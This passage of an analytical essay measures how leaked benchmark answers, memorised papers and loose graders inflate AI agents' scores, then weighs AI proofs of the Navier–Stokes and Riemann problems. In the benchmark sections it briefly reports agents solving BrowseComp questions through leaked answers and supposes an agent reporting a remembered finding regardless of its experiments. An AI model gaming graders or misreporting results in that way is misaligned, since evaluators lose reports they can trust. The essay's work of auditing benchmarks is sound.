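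The researchers also checked for overfitting with 19 tasks, most of them from fields that CORE-Bench does not cover, such as physics and engineering. The 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%, so the skill carried over. These results cannot show how much of the earlier progress was real, because the best models had already saturated v1.1 and the study did not include older models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored 46.7% on the old version.

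### Answers published on the web

Evaluators can cut off coding agents' internet access, but web research benchmarks require it. The benchmark questions and answers are often online, because researchers publish them for others to use and other sites copy them. An agent that searches for a question's wording may find a page with both the question and its answer. Evaluators can block the pages they know about, but new copies can appear at any time.

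BrowseComp is a set of hard questions that agents answer by searching the web. Anthropic first reported a score of 86.81% on it for a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6. An improved check of the runs later flagged 11 questions that the agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell to 86.57%.

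Losing three questions lowered the score by 0.24 points, which implies a benchmark of about 1,250 questions. Even if all 11 answers had been wrong without the leaks, the score would have fallen by less than one point. Anthropic's first check missed these cases, so the second may have missed others. But leaks would have to turn about 125 wrong answers into right ones to produce a gain of 10 points.

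Medical exam questions are more widely copied. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on six medical benchmarks and separated three kinds of exposure:

1. The search results include a page that probably hosts the benchmark.
2. The agent opens a page that contains the question or the passage behind it, without the answer.
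3. The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the third kind occurred on 507 of 2,089 questions. The agent answered about 95% of those correctly and 85% of the rest. If it would have answered 85% of the 507 correctly without the leak, retrieval added 2 to 3 points to its score.

The paper's main estimate is that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions whose search results showed no sign of the benchmark (20.8%). The comparison assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard. The agent opened a page containing the answer for only three of the 149 questions, so retrieved answers can directly account for at most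 2 points.

An agent can often visit pages containing benchmark answers without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another set of medical exam questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, because it already knew nearly all the answers. Some of that knowledge may come from training on these widely copied questions, which a test without web search cannot detect.

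### Rediscovering published findings

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that contamination is most serious for benchmarks built from research papers, because the papers are very likely in the models' training data.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, checked for contamination by comparing papers from before and after two models' training cutoffs. Their 30 main tasks come from papers on language model behavior. The agent receives a research question but not the method or the conclusion, and must design and run its own experiments. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

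A language model breaks the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and matches them. The score combines precision P, the share of the agent's claims that are right, with recall R, the share of the published claims that it found:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. The researchers rated each task's difficulty without looking at the scores, then compared older and newer papers within each difficulty level.

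| Model | Difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Neither model did consistently better on the older papers. When the differences are weighted by the number of tasks at each level, o4-mini has no advantage on the older papers and GPT-5 has one of about 7 points. With samples this small, a 7-point difference could arise by chance, but a real effect of that size could also go undetected.

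Wang, Bai and colleagues add that a model that remembers a paper still has to write and run code to recover its finding. This is only partial protection, because the grader scores just the final conclusion, and an agent could report the finding it remembers whatever its experiments showed. The researchers ran the tests mainly in August 2025, and newer models have since replaced both of the models they tested, so the result does not show how much newer models remember.

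### Comparison with coding benchmarks

Benchmarks outside software repair have the same kinds of faults as coding benchmarks, and the faults in their tasks and graders more often lowered strong agents' scores than raised them. On SWE-Bench Pro, defects that caused correct work to fail outnumbered those that made passing too easy by about three to one. Repairs to Terminal-Bench likewise raised more pass rates than they lowered. The exceptions are benchmarks whose graders have loose checks, such as KernelBench and CVE-Bench. Both overstated success by more than 30 points, about twice the overstatement that the strictest audit found on SWE-bench Verified.

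Retrieved answers raised scores much less outside coding. They added 14 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro in Cursor's tests, but less than one point on BrowseComp and probably no more than 3 on the medical benchmarks. A coding agent that finds the published fix has a complete solution to a task it might otherwise fail. The medical agents, however, already knew most of the answers, and Anthropic had blocked many of the leaks on BrowseComp.

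The Terminal-Bench audit is the most useful of these studies for judging gains between models, because the same 19 agents attempted both the faulty and the repaired tasks. But the strongest models it tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is more recent and points the other way, since signs of recall increased sharply from one model to the next. However, it covers only one developer's models and does not measure how recall affected their scores.

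## Results on problems with no known solution

All the benchmark tasks described so far had a solution before any agent attempted them. Even new coding tasks are written with a reference solution. An open problem in mathematics has no solution to recall or retrieve, so M and R in the sum P = S + M + R + F are zero.

F, the share of wrong solutions that are accepted as correct, is also close to zero for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Errors are still possible if the Lean statement differs from the one mathematicians set out to prove, so people have to check that the two are equivalent, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains.

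AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, so contamination cannot be the whole explanation for their progress. Five years ago, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), they struggled with simple grade-school word problems. If remembered answers, retrieved answers and lax tests accounted for all the progress since then, today's systems would solve no open problems, so even one solution would be enough to refute that explanation.

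A solver can have help without having seen a solution. Published papers may contain a method that needs only one more step, and building on it is ordinary mathematical work. Unpublished ideas are more troubling. If a mathematician types a draft into an AI tool and the company trains on it, the next model may seem to invent an idea that came from its training data. Knowing that somebody has succeeded also helps, because it shows where effort is likely to succeed. A problem may also be listed as open although a little-read paper solved it. That could affect some obscure entries on a long list, but it is very unlikely for the Navier–Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists have followed for decades.

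### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and feels a smooth outside force. The company described the work as follows:

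1. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down.
2. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), can blow up with no outside force.
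3. OpenAI's staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
4. The staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

The agents did the mathematics, and people chose the problems, moved the agents and spread the ideas. The agents solved one of the six Millennium problems then open.

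According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The pair had developed a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that blows up. Their combined solution needed an outside force that was not smooth, while the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta reports that the agents added the step of making the force smooth.

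Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been following the same route with help from several companies' models. By August 15 they had a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours, which it later connected with the pair. Buckmaster complained that hardly anyone else was working with smooth forces. He had put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions but got no answer. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he did not claim to know that OpenAI had used the drafts, but called for an independent investigation.

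OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It acknowledged the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and pointed out that its own proof was for the unforced one. At first it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's article on the proof, the company said it was impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system, including through training.

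The two months include August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but not the period when they wrote their earlier drafts. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the past year, so those drafts probably revealed less. The dates alone do not rule out a leak, because OpenAI began training the new model on August 28, about two weeks after the pair's Euler result. Outsiders can rely only on the company's statements about what went into the training.

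The pair had not solved the prize problem, so even after a complete leak the agents would still have had to extend the pair's results to the full Navier–Stokes equations. The pair had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes and the Euler result, which is for fluids without friction, and even a tiny amount of friction changes a fluid's behaviour profoundly. Buckmaster also described the first version of the Euler proof as "LLM generated", so much of the leaked material would have come from language models. A leak would matter a great deal for who gets credit, but it would hardly support the view that AI systems only repeat human solutions.

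### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis states that all the zeros in the vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1 lie on its centre line, at 1/2.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined Claude's work to understand how it related to earlier results. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one.

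In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also excludes zeros in the critical strip with real part below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region of the strip whose width shrinks to zero. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, as Leech and colleagues note, so the model was combining published ideas.

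The October result was still far from the full hypothesis. It limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, these limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

Alpöge and Claude completed their proof on November 20, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also checked and confirmed the proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version.

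In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge was a specialist who had already studied Claude's August result, and OpenAI's October paper had been public for six weeks. Neither Alpöge's guidance nor that paper could have supplied the finished proof, but the result was joint work and doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

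### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

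Unusually, OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The table applies the percentages from Leech and colleagues to the 372 problems, assuming that their 42% figure for complete Lean proofs is a share of problems rather than manuscripts.

| Result | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
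|---|---|---|
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Another 14 needed repairs in the first few days. Further errors could invalidate several results at once, because some manuscripts build on others. For example, the paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other manuscripts from the same release. Even if half of the 372 results failed, the model would still have solved or advanced almost 5% of the problems.

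Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs, which a system cannot produce that way.

The model also did surprisingly well on prominent problems, which one might expect to be harder. It solved 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, a rate of at least 18%, twice its overall rate. However, famous problems also attract more partial results, which help a model that knows the literature, and OpenAI used more than its standard procedure on at least one of them, the zeta function problem.

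Having read every paper on a problem gives a model an advantage over most mathematicians, but it is not contamination in the sense that matters for benchmarks, because the model still has to find what the papers lack. In *The Mathocalypse*, a response to the release, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find other uses for the "clever new ideas" in the released papers once they understand them. Hints in the prompts would be harder to excuse, but outsiders can look for them on only the ten problems for which OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning.

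### Failures, checkable work and gains between models

In October, OpenAI reported how many of its attempts had failed, which companies seldom do. In August, it had announced ten results by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would be a success rate of 2%.

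Nobody has confirmed the rumour. If it were true and the two sets of problems were equally hard, the rate would have risen from 2% to 9% between the two models, and memorised answers could not explain the gain. But the August problems may well have been harder than the average problem on the October list, because OpenAI chose problems whose main results had not improved for at least a decade.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that outsiders know nothing about the system's design, training or failure rate. Marcus suggests that it may be a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers, with no wider ability. The objection about the failure rate was mistaken, since OpenAI had given the number of attempts, but the point about checking is a serious one. If a system has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance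 of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99.9% for 10,000. A proof-checking program can then pick out the correct proof. In most other fields, nobody can easily tell the right answer from thousands of wrong ones, so the same system would be of little use.

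The record only partly fits this explanation. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument before GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean, and fewer than half of the October results have a complete Lean proof, so the system reached most of them without one. OpenAI may still have trained the model on problems that a computer could grade, so its success in mathematics doesn't establish how well it would do on, say, a vague request to redesign a company's software.

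These results also don't show how much of the gain between two ordinary coding models is real. The strongest results came from models that the public could not use, and some took enormous amounts of computing. The Navier–Stokes proof used about 130 billion output tokens, whereas Leech and colleagues put a typical October result at very roughly 1 to 20 million. Part of the achievement comes from using thousands of times more tokens, much as looser limits accounted for part of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro.

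Evaluators could use the October list for a proper measurement by giving the same 4,000 problems to an older model with the same budget and no web access. For models trained after OpenAI published the proofs, only the 3,600 or so remaining problems are still uncontaminated. Leech and colleagues estimate a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result, so running one model on the whole list would cost $400,000 to $4 million if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones.
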